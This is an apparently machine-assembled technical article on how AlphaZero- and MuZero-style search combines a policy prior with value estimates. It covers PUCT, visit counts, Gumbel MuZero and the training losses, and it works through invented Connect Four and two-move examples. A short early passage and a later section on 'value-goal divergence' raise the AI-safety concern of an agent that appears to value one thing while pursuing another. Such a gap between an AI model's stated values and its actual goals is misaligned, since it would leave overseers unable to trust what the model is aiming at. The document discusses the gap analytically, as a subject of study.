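# Policy prior and value head in search-based agents such as AlphaZero and MuZero

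## The two heads and the search that uses them

AlphaZero and MuZero are programs from the AI company DeepMind that learn to play games at a superhuman level. AlphaZero, published in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. MuZero, published in 2019, learned the same three games without being given the rules, and also learned 57 Atari video games. Both programs choose moves by searching ahead, guided by a neural network with two outputs, called heads. The policy head gives a probability to each available action, and the value head estimates the eventual result from a position.

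The policy prior and the value head can point to different moves, and the agent's choice then depends on how the search combines them. This is somewhat relevant to AI safety, because an agent can appear to value one thing and pursue another. There may be less room for such a gap in an agent that uses its value estimates every time it acts than in one that stops using them after training.

Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the pairing of search with position evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also identifies it in Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In such chess programs, people wrote and tuned the evaluation by hand. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned its evaluation instead. It used two separate networks, which DeepMind (2017) described as a policy network to select the next move and a value network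 to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, merged the two into one network, and AlphaZero applied that design to chess and shogi a few weeks later.

### One position, and the words for it

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests AlphaZero on Connect Four, a game small enough to show all of AlphaZero's parts. Two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four of their own discs wins. Suppose Red plays column 4 and then column 3, and Yellow replies each time by dropping a disc on top of Red's. Red now has two neighbouring discs on the bottom row, and it is Red's turn.

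Red can force a win from here by playing column 5. That makes three in a row along the bottom, with room for a fourth disc at either end, and Yellow can block only one end. (Column 2 wins in the same way.)

The *state* is the arrangement of discs and whose turn it is. An *action* is a legal move, here one of seven columns. A *reward* is a number the agent receives for what has happened. In AlphaZero it comes only at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state.

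The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. In games that give rewards along the way, later rewards usually count for less. In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) multiply each future reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, and add up the results. A state's value always depends on the policy the agent follows. The position above has a value of +1 if Red goes on to complete the row, and less if Red moves at random.

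### The network

The network takes a state s and returns both outputs at once. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write this as (p, v) = f(s), where p is the list of move probabilities and v is the estimated result.

The two heads share most of their layers. In AlphaGo Zero, a common tower of 39 or 79 layers processes the board. The policy head adds two layers and outputs 362 numbers, one for each point on the Go board and one for passing. The value head adds three layers and outputs a single number between −1 and +1. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared this merged network with a pair of separate ones trained on the same games. Merging made the move predictions slightly less accurate, but it reduced the error of the value estimates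 and raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points. A 200-point Elo lead means a 75% chance of winning. Training moves the policy head's output towards the results of past searches and the value head's output towards the results of finished games.

In the Connect Four position, the policy head of a half-trained network might give column 4 a probability of 0.50, column 5 a probability of 0.20 and column 2 a probability of 0.15, with the remaining 0.15 spread over the other four columns. These numbers, and those that follow for the same position, are invented but plausible, since column 4 is the centre column, where discs are usually well placed.

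### One simulation, step by step

Before deciding whether to play column 4, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations with the current position at its root. Each of the search's many simulations goes from the root down to a new position and back. For every action in the tree, the program stores a visit count N, a search value Q and a prior P. The search value is the average of all evaluations that have come back through that action, and the prior is the policy head's probability for it. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that "prior" does not have its classic Bayesian sense here.

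The search loop has changed little since 2017, and *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes it much as the original papers do. Each simulation descends from the root, following the action with the highest score at each position. The score is the search value plus a bonus that favours actions with a high prior and few visits. Early in the search there are hardly any evaluations, so the prior dominates, and the first descent in the example goes through column 4.

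The descent stops at a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds this position, creates an entry with zero visits for each legal reply, and runs the network once. The policy head's probabilities become the priors of the replies, and the value head's number becomes the evaluation of the position. Earlier Go programs, including AlphaGo, also played such positions out to the end with fast, rough moves and used the results. AlphaGo Zero dropped these playouts, and since then the value head has been the only source of evaluations for unfinished games.

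The backup comes last. It passes the evaluation up the path to the root, adding one visit to each action along the way and updating its average value. In a two-player game, the evaluation changes sign at each level because what is good for Yellow is bad for Red. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) includes this step explicitly. If the value head rates the position after column 4 at −0.1 for Yellow, who moves next, column 4 gets a search value of +0.1 for Red.

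Suppose the next simulation goes through column 5, and the value head rates the resulting position at −0.8 for Yellow. Column 5 then has a search value of +0.8 for Red. A later simulation goes through column 5 again and on to Yellow's block in column 6. The value head rates this position, with Red to move, at +0.9. The simulation after that continues to Red's winning disc in column 2, which ends the game, so the program skips the network and takes the exact result, +1, from the rules. The search value of column 5 is now (0.8 + 0.9 + 1) / 3 = 0.9, compared with 0.1 for column 4.

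As a result, more and more of the remaining simulations go through column 5. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a move that looked promising may turn out to allow a strong reply, while a less obvious one may lead to better positions.

### From visit counts to a move

AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move during training, and AlphaGo Zero 1,600. When the budget runs out, the program looks at how often the search took each action at the root. These counts give the search policy, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) writes as

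π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all actions b at the root, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the policy favours the leader. Say that 600 of 800 simulations went through column 5, 120 through column 2, 60 through column 4 and 5 through each of the others. With τ = 1 the search policy gives column 5 a probability of 0.75. With τ = 0.5 that rises to about 0.95, and as τ approaches zero it approaches 1.

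In matches, AlphaZero plays the most visited action. In training, it draws a move at random from the search policy, which keeps the games varied. AlphaGo Zero sampled moves this way for the first 30 moves of each training game, then played the most visited move. After each move, it kept the part of the tree below the action it had played, including the visit counts, and discarded the rest.

The agent chooses its move by visit count rather than search value because an action can have a high average after a single overly high evaluation. It collects hundreds of visits only if its average stays high over many evaluations, or if its prior is very high. Neither head determines the move directly. The policy head affects which actions the simulations explore, the value head affects the evaluations they return, and the visit counts depend on both.

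### What AlphaZero starts with and what MuZero has to learn

The Connect Four search relied on the rules at every step to determine which columns were open, what the board looked like after each move, and whether four in a row had won the game for Red. AlphaZero has these rules from the start, as an exact simulator.

MuZero replaces the simulator with three learned functions, as described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) and, more recently, in *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The representation function turns what the agent observes, such as the board or the last few frames of a video game, into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and, through the reward head, the immediate reward.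 The prediction function contains the policy head and the value head, which take hidden states as input instead of boards.

The model is trained only to predict rewards, policies and values accurately over a few imagined steps, five in the original experiments, so its hidden states need not resemble a board. The search runs much as before, with 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari.

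| | AlphaZero's search | MuZero's search |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a move | The simulator computes it exactly | The dynamics function predicts a hidden state |
| Legal moves | The rules exclude illegal moves throughout the tree | The environment excludes them at the root only |
| End of the game | The simulation stops and the rules give the result | The simulation can run on, and the network supplies the value |
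| Rewards along the way | None | The reward head predicts them |

Because rewards can arrive at any step, MuZero's backup, unlike AlphaZero's, also includes predicted rewards. For a path of n further steps, it passes up r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv, where the r terms are the predicted rewards and v is the value head's estimate of the return after step n. In the Connect Four example, the third evaluation of column 5 was an exact +1 from the rules, where MuZero's search would have only a network estimate. MuZero learns from the true results of the games it plays, but its search uses only predicted results, and errors in the learned model can distort the search in ways that an exact simulator rules out.

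### The contrast with actor-critic agents

Many reinforcement learning agents have a policy output and a value output but never search. In actor-critic agents, the policy is called the actor and the value estimator is called the critic. During training, the critic estimates how much reward will follow under the current policy, and the training procedure shifts the actor towards actions that the critic scores well. According to Yang, Mishani and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models*, standard deployment uses only the actor and in effect discards what the critic has learned. With the outputs imagined above, an agent deployed this way would play column 4 however highly its critic rated column 5.

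The actor and critic can also be mismatched during training. *Actor-Critic without Actor* (2025) describes an inevitable "policy lag", because the actor needs its own updates before it reflects the critic's latest ones. To avoid this, the paper removes the separate actor and derives actions from the critic.

Actor-critic agents and search-based agents such as AlphaZero differ more in how people run them than in how the network is built. Yang and colleagues took an actor-critic model for controlling a robot arm and used it in a search, where the actor proposed movements and the critic estimated the remaining cost of reaching the goal. They had trained the model in a space without obstacles, and it handled added obstacles much better with the search. Conversely, anyone can switch off AlphaZero's search and play the policy head's top move every time. The value head then has no effect on the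 choice of move, like a critic that is discarded after training.

### Head disagreement and value-goal divergence

*Head disagreement* occurs when a network's policy head gives its highest probability to one action, but its value head gives its best rating, from the point of view of the player about to move, to the position that follows a different action. Some papers call this policy-value misalignment. In the example, the policy head favours column 4, but the value head rates the position after column 5 at +0.8 and the position after column 4 at only +0.1. One can check for disagreement without running a search or playing a game, by running the network on the current position and on every position one move away.

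Disagreement, as defined here, doesn't depend on which head is right or how much the choice of move matters. If the policy head favoured column 2 and the value head rated column 5 slightly higher, the heads would disagree even though both moves win.

*Value-goal divergence* occurs when the outcomes that the value head rates highly differ from the outcomes that the agent pursues. An agent pursues an outcome if its behaviour steers towards that outcome from many different starting points, so a single position cannot establish a divergence. For example, a Connect Four agent would show value-goal divergence if its value head gave top ratings to completed rows of four, but the agent stacked discs in the centre game after game and passed up winning moves.

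Head disagreement does not imply value-goal divergence. In the worked example, the heads disagree, but the search sends most of its simulations through column 5, and the agent plays the move that its value head rated highest. The rate of disagreement also does not determine the size of a divergence. If a raw network's heads differed only when a win was available, they would agree in most positions, but the network would still miss every win.

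Both terms also lack any check against perfect play. Kong and colleagues compared their trained AlphaZero with a perfect Connect Four solver over 60 games of self-play, and its moves matched the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from positions where the two heads agree and the agent plays the move they favour, but both heads are wrong.

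## How search weighs the prior against the values

### The selection rule

The score that guides each simulation down the tree is, for an action a in a state s,

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N / (1 + n(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the action's search value, P(s,a) is its prior, n(s,a) is the number of times the search has taken it from this position, and N is the sum of those counts over all actions. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, the bonus. AlphaZero and MuZero both use this rule, usually called PUCT, although in MuZero c grows slowly as visits accumulate.

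The bonus is proportional to the prior, so an action with a prior of 0.50 starts with fifty times the bonus of an action with a prior of 0.01. An action's bonus falls when the search visits it, because its n increases, and rises slightly when the search visits another action, because only √N increases. Since √N has no upper limit, every action with a prior above zero would eventually get a visit, but this may take far more simulations than the search is allowed to run.

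The bonus shrinks as the search goes on. If an action keeps receiving a share x of the visits, its bonus is roughly cP/(x√N), so quadrupling the visits halves it. The search value does not shrink in this way, so in a long search the value eventually dominates the score.

Older tree searches used a bonus of c√(log N / (1 + n)), without a prior. It came from UCB1, a rule with proven guarantees for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Weichart (2025) points out that nobody has fully derived PUCT from UCB1. PUCT's bonus has a different shape, and researchers generally assume its designers found it by experiment.

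### Two moves

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, and the policy head gives them priors of 0.99 and 0.01. Every evaluation through A is 0.2 and every evaluation through B is 0.7, so the two heads favor different moves. Let c be 1.5, and let unvisited moves have a search value of 0. When N is zero, the scores are tied, and the first visit goes to A.

As long as A has had all N visits, the two scores are

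A: 0.2 + 1.485√N / (1 + N)

B: 0.015√N

After 50 visits, A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.11. A's score slowly falls as B's rises, and they cross at about 0.28, between 347 and 348 visits. The 349th simulation is the first to try B. It returns 0.7, which raises B's score to 0.84. B overtakes A just after N reaches 696, when each move has 348 visits, and continues to receive every visit until N reaches about 13,800.

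| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | B's share of visits | B's share in the exact solution, if both values were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 348 | 348 | 0 | 0% | 84% |
| 696 | 348 | 348 | 50% | 89% |
| 800 | 348 | 452 | 57% | 90% |

The last column comes from a formula explained below. A program that plays its most visited move plays B after 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used in training. After 50, the number MuZero used for Atari, it plays A without ever searching B. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, also finds some moves with more simulations that it misses with fewer.

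The network needed only one evaluation of the position after B to return the value of 0.7, but the prior delayed that evaluation for 348 simulations. Until then, the value head's high rating of B had no effect on the search.

### Visit counts as a compromise

The selection rule looks arbitrary, but the visit counts it produces have a simple description. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that they track the solution of an optimization problem, which is to find the distribution y over actions that maximises

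q · y − λ_N KL(P, y)

The first term, q · y, is the sum of q(a)y(a) over all actions, which is the average search value of an action drawn from y. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the prior P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P, y), is the sum of P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)) over all actions. It is zero when y equals the prior, and it grows without limit as y(a) approaches zero for any action with a positive prior. Reinforcement learning methods that do not search often use similar penalties to keep each policy update small, an approach generally called regularized policy optimization.

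The factor λ_N sets the size of the penalty:

λ_N = c√N / (|A| + N)

where |A| is the number of available actions. It appears once the selection rule is written in terms of visit shares. Grill and colleagues count one extra visit per action, to avoid dividing by zero, so that an action's visit share is (1 + n)/(|A| + N). The bonus in the selection rule is then exactly λ_N times the prior divided by the visit share.

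Differentiating the objective with respect to y(a) gives q(a) + λ_N P(a)/y(a). This is the selection score again, with y(a) in place of the visit share. By always taking the action with the highest score, the search adds each visit where it raises the objective fastest. At the maximum, the scores of all actions must be equal, since otherwise moving some probability from one action to another would raise the objective further. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* draws attention to this property. If α is the common score, then

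y(a) = λ_N P(a) / (α − q(a))

and α is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. No formula gives α directly when there are many actions, but a computer finds it quickly by trial and correction.

After 50 visits, with both moves' values known, λ_N is 1.5 × 7.07 / 52 = 0.204 and α is 0.7034. A's probability is 0.204 × 0.99 / 0.5034 = 0.40, and B's is 0.204 × 0.01 / 0.0034 = 0.60. After 800 visits, λ_N is 0.053 and B's probability is 0.90.

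λ_N rises until N reaches the number of actions, then falls. At the root of a Go search with 362 actions, it rises for the first 362 visits, nearly half of an 800-simulation budget. For large N, λ_N approaches c/√N, so the penalty halves each time the number of visits quadruples. Even a long search never drops an action entirely. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* illustrates this with two slot machines that pay out 60% and 40% of the time. The search keeps choosing the worse machine, at a rate proportional to 1/√N.

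Grill and colleagues also proved that the action the search chooses next never has a visit share larger than its probability in the solution. If the solution stayed constant during the search, no action's visit share would differ from that action's probability by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). With two actions (|A| = 2) and 50 visits (N = 50), the bound is 1/52, about 2 percentage points.

### Values that depend on where the search has looked

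The theorem's bound of 2 percentage points applies to the solution computed from the search's current values. The table's exact solution, which gives B 60%, uses different q values. After 50 simulations B has no visits, so its search value is still the default of 0. With q values of 0.2 and 0, the solution gives B a probability of 0.5%. B's visit share, counting the extra visit, is 1.9%, so the difference is 1.4 points, within the bound.

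The result establishes that the search distributes its visits sensibly given its current values, but not that those values are good or that the search has explored the right parts of the tree to obtain them. The prior appears directly in the penalty and also affects q, because it influences which moves the search evaluates and which replies it examines beneath them. Only the prior's effect through the penalty fades at the rate of λ_N.

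The bound's assumption of a constant solution is also unrealistic, because in a real search q changes with nearly every simulation, throughout the tree. For example, B's first visit raises the solution's probability for B from 0.3% to 84%, but B's visit share takes hundreds more simulations to catch up.

The theorem does not require the evaluations to be correct. Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) note in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* that a policy can improve according to approximate search values without improving in the actual task. If the value head's rating of 0.7 for B were wrong, the search would still move towards B.

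### Noise, unvisited moves and temperature

Several common techniques make the search try neglected moves earlier. The next table shows how many visits A receives in the two-move example before B gets its first, with one change at a time.

| Change | Visits to A before B's first |
|---|---|
| None | 348 |
| Root noise raises B's prior to 0.13 | 9 |
| B starts at the average of the evaluations so far, 0.2 | 99 |
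| B starts at −1, the value of a loss | about 6,600 |
| Prior flattened with a temperature of 2 | 15 |

*Root noise* is a random set of probabilities over the legal moves, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution and mixed into the prior at the root. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* describes its purpose as making training games more varied. AlphaGo Zero used three parts prior to one part noise, so if B received half of the noise, its prior would rise from 0.01 to 0.13. The help is limited because AlphaZero adds noise only in training and only at the root. If B were a reply two moves deeper, its prior would stay at 0.01.

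If the policy head is already right, adding noise to its output can also make the result worse than playing from the raw network, as Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*.

The score of an unvisited move matters just as much, and programs set it differently. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* uses a starting value of 0 for every move, which stands for a draw when results run from −1 to +1. Danihelka and colleagues describe AlphaZero's values on a scale from 0 to 1, where a starting value of 0 stands for a loss. Grill and colleagues use the lowest search value found anywhere in the tree. When A looks good, any of these low starting values delays B. Starting B at the average of the evaluations so far removes this extra delay, leaving only the delay caused by A's 99-to-1 advantage in the prior. A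 very high starting value would make the search try every move at least once, which takes hundreds of simulations per position in Go.

*Prior temperature* flattens or sharpens the policy head's output before the search uses it, just as the temperature τ does with visit counts afterwards. A temperature of 2 turns priors of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.91 and 0.09. Unlike root noise, prior temperature can apply throughout the tree and in matches, but flattening also uses more simulations on moves whose low priors were correct.

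Weichart generated artificial trees, computed the true value of every action, and turned those values into priors with an adjustable temperature. After 1,000 simulations, searches with sharp priors had lost much less reward to poor choices than searches with uniform ones. However, the sharp priors always favoured the best action because he computed them from the true values. In the two-move example, a sharp prior points away from the best action.

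### Acting on the exact solution

Visit counts only approximate the exact solution, but a program can compute that solution from its search values and use it directly. Grill and colleagues tested four versions of MuZero that do this. One drew its real moves from the exact solution, another drew moves from it at every step inside the tree, a third used it as the training target for the policy head, and the fourth did all three.

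They gave three reasons to expect an improvement. When the search discovers a promising action, the exact solution changes at once, but visit counts take time to reflect it. Visit shares are also coarse when there are few simulations. For example, five visits can only produce multiples of 20%. Training on visit shares also gives any action the search never tried a target of zero, however good it might be.

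The experiments used a reduced version of MuZero, with settings tuned to favour the original algorithm. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the fully modified version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move and about as well with around 24. Most of the gain came from the training target with 5 simulations, but from sampling moves inside the tree with 50, perhaps because positions deep in the tree have few visits even when the root has many. On one of four simulated walking and running tasks, the modified version scored 644 and MuZero scored 533. On the other three, the modified version was within 2% of MuZero.

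The exact solution's speed is a drawback when an early evaluation is wrong. In the example, one evaluation of B at 0.7 is enough to give B 84%. If a second evaluation would have shown that B loses, an agent acting on the exact solution at that moment would probably play B, whereas an agent acting on visit counts would still play A.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) drops the selection rule altogether. Its method, RMCTS, divides the simulations among the moves in proportion to their priors and does the same at every position below. It then works back up to the root, computing the exact solution at each position. Because the positions to visit are known in advance, the program can send them to the network in large batches.

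In the two-move example with 50 simulations, RMCTS uses one on the position itself and divides the other 49 between the moves. B's share is 0.49 of a simulation, so it has a 49% chance of getting one visit. If B gets that visit, its probability rises to nearly 60%; otherwise it falls to zero. With 800 simulations, B is certain to get at least seven visits. The prior alone therefore determines how RMCTS allocates its simulations, while the final move probabilities depend mostly on the values.

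RMCTS played Othello against the standard search in matches of 64 games, with the same network on both sides. With 256 simulations each, RMCTS lost by an average of 4.0 discs, most likely because it cannot redirect simulations towards moves that turn out well. With 512 simulations against the standard search's 256, it won by an average of 7.2 discs and took 0.18 seconds per game instead of 2.3. In training, where the standard search can also use batches, networks trained with RMCTS reached the same quality in about a third of the time.

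### Gumbel MuZero

Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the search for small simulation budgets. They began with an example in which a natural approach does worse than no search at all. Three moves have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0, 0 and 1. An agent with two simulations examines the two moves with the highest priors and plays the better one, so it always gets 0. An agent that drew its move from the prior without searching would average 0.2.

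The program chooses the candidates at random, favoring moves with higher priors. For every legal move, it draws a random number g(a) from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior. The m moves with the highest totals become the candidates, which is equivalent to drawing m different moves from the prior one after another. In the three-move case with m = 2, the third move is a candidate 49% of the time.

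The program then divides its simulations among the candidates using a procedure called Sequential Halving. It visits all candidates equally often, discards the lower-scoring half, and repeats with the rest. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which used the method to design chemical processes, gives the numbers for 200 simulations and 16 candidates. Each of the 16 gets 3 simulations, each of the remaining 8 gets 6, each of the next 4 gets 12, and the last 2 get 28 each. The program plays the winner, and visit counts no longer determine the move.

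Candidates are ranked by

g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)), with σ(q) = (c_visit + max n) · c_scale · q

where max n is the visit count of the most visited move. The random number g(a) is the same one that the program used to choose the candidates. Drawing a new one would count the prior twice, since a move with a high prior has already benefited from it by becoming a candidate. Danihelka and colleagues proved that if the values are correct, the chosen move is on average at least as good as a move drawn from the prior. AlphaZero's search has no such guarantee.

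In the two-move example both moves become candidates, and with 50 simulations each gets 25. A's advantage in the logarithm of the prior is log 99, or 4.6. With the settings for board games, c_visit = 50 and c_scale = 1, B's advantage in value contributes (50 + 25) × 0.5 = 37.5, so B wins almost every time. With the Atari setting, c_scale = 0.1, it contributes only 3.75, and A is still more likely to be chosen. The weight this search gives the values relative to the prior therefore still depends on tuning. On the Atari game Beam Rider, scores fell when Danihelka and colleagues set c_scale high enough for the values to outweigh the prior. They regard it as a game where the screen does not show everything that matters, which makes value estimates less reliable.

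Gumbel MuZero's training target for the policy head needs a value for every move, including unvisited ones. It uses *completed Q-values*, which give every unvisited move the same estimate of the position's overall value. This estimate combines the value head's output with the prior-weighted average of the visited moves' search values. The target is then proportional to P(a) · exp(σ(q(a))). An unvisited move is treated as average, so it loses probability if the visited moves turn out well and gains some if they turn out badly. AlphaZero's target, which is based on visit counts, would give the same move zero probability.

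This target solves nearly the same optimization problem as before, but with the two distributions in the penalty swapped to give KL(y, P). The swap matters for moves with low priors. With AlphaZero's λ_N, the swapped penalty would give B about 10% after 50 visits and 99% after 800, compared with 60% and 90% under the original penalty. It keeps y closer to P while λ_N is large and lets y move further from P once λ_N is small.

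Gumbel MuZero improved on MuZero most when the search used few simulations per move. In 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed to learn with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero also learned with 2. In 19×19 Go with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or slightly exceeded MuZero's performance.

The redesign can help a move that the policy head badly underrates, but only if the move is drawn as a candidate. The search divides its early visits equally among the candidates and never visits any other move at the root, however long it runs. Most of the Go experiments used at most 16 candidates. In Go matches, Danihelka and colleagues also set the random numbers to zero, so the candidates were the moves with the highest priors. Below the root, the standard version of Gumbel MuZero keeps the old selection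 rule, so the search takes as long as before to visit low-prior replies there.

### Taking uncertainty into account

PUCT treats an average of 0.7 in the same way whether the evaluations behind it were all close to 0.7 or ranged from −1 to +1. Weichart's PUCT-V adds the spread of those evaluations to the score:

Q + c₁ · P · σ̂ · √N / (1 + n) + c₂ · P · log N / (1 + n)

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the evaluations backed up through the action. The first bonus stays large when these evaluations vary widely and disappears when they all agree, so the search stops visiting an action whose value is already clear. Weichart derived the rule by reversing Grill and colleagues' argument. He started from an older formula without a prior, found the optimization problem it corresponds to, and put the prior into the penalty. A second rule, UCT-V-P, applies the same idea to a bonus closer to the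 original UCB1.

He trained agents with 64 simulations per move on Animal Shogi, a small version of shogi, and measured their win rates against a fixed opponent. PUCT-V won 75% of its games, compared with 55% for PUCT. UCT-V-P won 71%, compared with 52% for its counterpart without the spread term. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and the PUCT-V runs ranged from 60% to 86%. On a set of simplified Atari games, PUCT-V beat PUCT in the two with random events, Asterix and Seaquest, and performed about as well as PUCT in the others. Neither PUCT-V nor UCT-V-P took measurably more computing time. Both still multiply every bonus by the prior, so they do little to help a move like B before its first visit.

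Visit count is another rough measure of uncertainty, but it can mislead. A neural network returns the same output each time it evaluates a position, so repeated evaluations add no information. This is a problem when several parallel simulations reach the same position. The particle search of Oren and colleagues spreads its paths out by sampling them from a flattened version of Gumbel MuZero's policy. It then merges duplicates and counts only the effective number of different evaluations. In chess, Go and several control tasks, it matched or beat the usual ways of running the search in parallel.

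Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, build uncertainty into the balance between prior and values itself. Gumbel MuZero multiplies all values at a position by the same factor, which depends on the most visited move. The new rule gives each move its own factor:

y(a) ∝ P(a) · exp( w(a) · A(a) / β ), with w(a) = τ² / (τ² + σ²(a))

A(a) is the move's advantage, its value minus the prior-weighted average over all moves. The variance σ²(a) measures the uncertainty of that advantage, and the constants τ and β set the scale. In the tree search, the program assumes that each value's uncertainty is inversely proportional to the move's visit count. In the two-move example, the prior-weighted average is 0.205, so B has an advantage of 0.495 and A is almost average. After one visit, B's weight is low and the prior still has a large influence. As more visits confirm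 B's value of 0.7, its weight rises towards 1. This addresses the weakness of the exact solution, which responds as strongly to one evaluation as to a hundred.

On 9×9 Go, agents trained with this rule were 108 Elo points stronger than Gumbel AlphaZero, averaged over five training runs each, which corresponds to winning about 65% of games. Oren and colleagues then added a third output to the network, a critic that estimates the value of each action directly. With the critic, the gap widened to 277 points, or about 83% of games.

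Completed Q-values give every unvisited move the same number, so they don't distinguish a move like B from the others until the search visits it. A critic can rate B at 0.7 before its first visit. Such ratings are less reliable, and Gumbel AlphaZero, which has no separate weight for each move's uncertainty, became weaker when given the same critic. Oren and colleagues also compared the search rules on identical networks to separate the rules' effect on play from their effect on training. The new rule with the critic was the strongest of all the Gumbel and PUCT variants they tested, at every simulation budget, in both 9×9 Go and chess.

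## Why two heads trained together can disagree

AlphaZero trains both heads at once, on positions from its own games, by adjusting the network's weights θ to reduce a single loss. Silver and colleagues write the loss for one position as

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head, where v is the head's estimate and z is the final result of the game (+1, 0 or −1) for the player to move. The second term trains the policy head by comparing its probabilities p with the search policy π, adding up π(a) log p(a) over all moves. The third term discourages large weights, which limits overfitting. Its constant c is unrelated to the one in the selection rule.

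### What each head learns

In the Connect Four position, the search policy gave column 5 a probability of 0.75 and column 4 only 0.075, while the policy head had given them 0.20 and 0.50. The second term of the loss is then 1.63. Its minimum is 0.82, reached when the policy head matches the search policy exactly, and it is above zero because the search policy is spread over several moves. If the value head estimated +0.3 and Red went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.

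When a position comes up many times, the loss is lowest if v equals the average result and p equals the average search policy. If Red wins seven games out of ten from a position, draws one and loses two, the ideal v is +0.5. The policy head therefore learns to predict the policy a search would produce at that position, while the value head learns to predict the average result of games in which an agent searches at every move.

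The policy target is also more detailed than the value target, because each position has its own search policy while all positions from one game share a result. The chess run in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* produced 209 million training positions from 3.25 million games, or about 64 positions per result. A blunder late in a game can change the value target for every position before it.

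### No term compares the heads

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon et al., 2023) points out that the loss rewards each head's accuracy separately but does not require the heads to be consistent with each other. A network can give a winning move a high probability and still rate the position as lost.

Head disagreement depends on the value head's ratings of the positions one move ahead, which the loss at the current position does not include. In the Connect Four example, the rating of the position after column 4 enters the loss only if Red plays column 4, which happens in 7.5% of training games from the current position when the temperature is 1.

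The loss has no term that rewards agreement between the two heads. This allows disagreement to persist, but something else has to cause it. If both heads were perfect and described the same player, they would agree without such a term, apart from ties. Grupen and colleagues' claim that the misalignment is a direct consequence of the loss therefore seems slightly too strong.

### Visit counts as a lesson for the policy head

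One cause is the search budget. In the two-move example, the value head correctly rates B higher than A, but without root noise the first 50 simulations all go to A. A search of 50 simulations therefore produces a policy target of 100% A, regardless of the value head's rating of B, and training pushes B's prior even lower.

With 800 simulations, the target is 43% A and 57% B. If the policy head learned these numbers exactly, the next search of the same length would give B about 96% of its visits, so the disagreement would be gone after one round of training.

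Searches in real training often use too few visits to converge. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, 600-visit and 10,000-visit searches with the same network chose the same best move in only 72.4% of positions. The project also tried giving fewer visits to positions where a short search seemed sufficient. This produced training targets closer to those of a deep search than uniform budgets would have, but the trained networks were roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker. One explanation is that many of the short searches mostly returned the network's own prior, so the network learned little from them.

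Even a search that has found the best move spends some visits on other moves. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) explain in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the policy head has to keep some probability on every move the search visited, because the second term of the loss equals KL(π, p) plus a constant that the network cannot change.

The network studied, a released Leela Chess Zero model, was trained on such targets. In one endgame with 24 legal moves, only one move gives immediate mate. The policy head assigns that move a probability of 68.7% and assigns 26.6% to a check that does not mate, even though the value head predicts the result with near certainty. The mating move ranks first, but an agent sampling moves from the policy head would miss it almost a third of the time.

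When the policy head's top move is wrong, its second choice is usually right. The network's top move was wrong in 6,840 of 231,739 puzzle positions, and in 71% of those 6,840 the solution ranked second. A small error in the policy head can swap two such moves, and the value head may well rank them correctly.

Some of the breadth does not reflect the quality of the moves. If all moves have the same search value, the exact solution from the previous section is the prior, so the policy head learns to keep its existing preferences. Root noise and forced visits also affect the visit counts. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a method that forces the search to try alternatives at the root, then removes those visits from the training target if the search did not otherwise favour the move.

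### Results from a stronger player

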